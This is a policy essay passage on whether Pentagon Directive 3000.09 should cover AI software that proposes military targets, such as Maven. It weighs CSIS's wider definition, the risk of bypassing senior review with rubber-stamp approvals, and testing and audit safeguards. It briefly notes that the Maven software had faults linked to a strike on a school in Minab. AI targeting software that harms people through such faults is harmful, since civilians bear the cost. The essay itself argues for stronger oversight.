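Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that aren't weapon systems. If software that proposes targets were part of a weapon, it would probably make the weapon semi-autonomous, because the directive's glossary puts "cuing potential targets to operators" in that category. The larger uncertainty is what counts as selecting a target. The glossary requires an operator to keep control over that decision, but it doesn't require the operator to know anything specific about the target or spend a minimum amount of time on it. Tan thinks it is unclear where the directive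 would place AI that proposes courses of action to commanders.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should be wider because the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and chooses when to attack. It recommends that the rules cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or on a server. The paper also urges the United States to build such software quickly, warning that Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine, and does not propose the wider definition as a way to slow the technology down.

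The proposed definition would close one gap, because a headquarters program that ordered strikes by itself would clearly need approval. But it would still apply only when no person intervenes, so Maven would remain outside it as long as an officer clicks on each target, even if the officer never rejects one.

The best reason to cover such software is that an army could otherwise avoid the rules by moving the choice of targets out of the weapon. Suppose the Pentagon rejects the river system as too dangerous. The army could install the same planning software at headquarters, send its targets to ordinary missiles and have a captain approve each one. The software would recommend the same bridges for the same reasons. This would be a real improvement if the captain had time to study each bridge, but otherwise the army would have avoided the senior review without changing much else.

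There are good reasons not to treat target-list software as an autonomous weapon. A person can refuse the software's recommendations, a safeguard that a weapon out of contact lacks, and the law already applies to that person. Limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search make sense for a circling munition but are harder to apply to a server that thousands of people use every day. A definition broad enough to include target-list software could also cover maps, databases and video players, because they also influence which targets a staff chooses.

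The senior review would fit particularly poorly. After the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon and its contractor made dozens of changes to Maven. If three senior officials had needed to approve every substantial change twice, the software's faults might have lasted longer. A wider definition would also make a treaty harder to negotiate, since the CCW took more than a decade to agree on the narrow definition.

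The directive's semi-autonomous category is a better starting point. Weapons in this category don't need senior approval, but they do need realistic testing, data sources that the relevant staff can audit, and an interface that makes clear what the machine does and what the operator must do. The Pentagon could apply these requirements to any software that proposes targets, without classifying it as a weapon. Testers could then check whether the software flags an outdated record and whether officers notice when it doesn't.

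Such a rule would also have to set conditions for approving a target, such as what evidence an officer must see and how many targets one officer may approve in an hour. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the 2019 principles contains such a limit.
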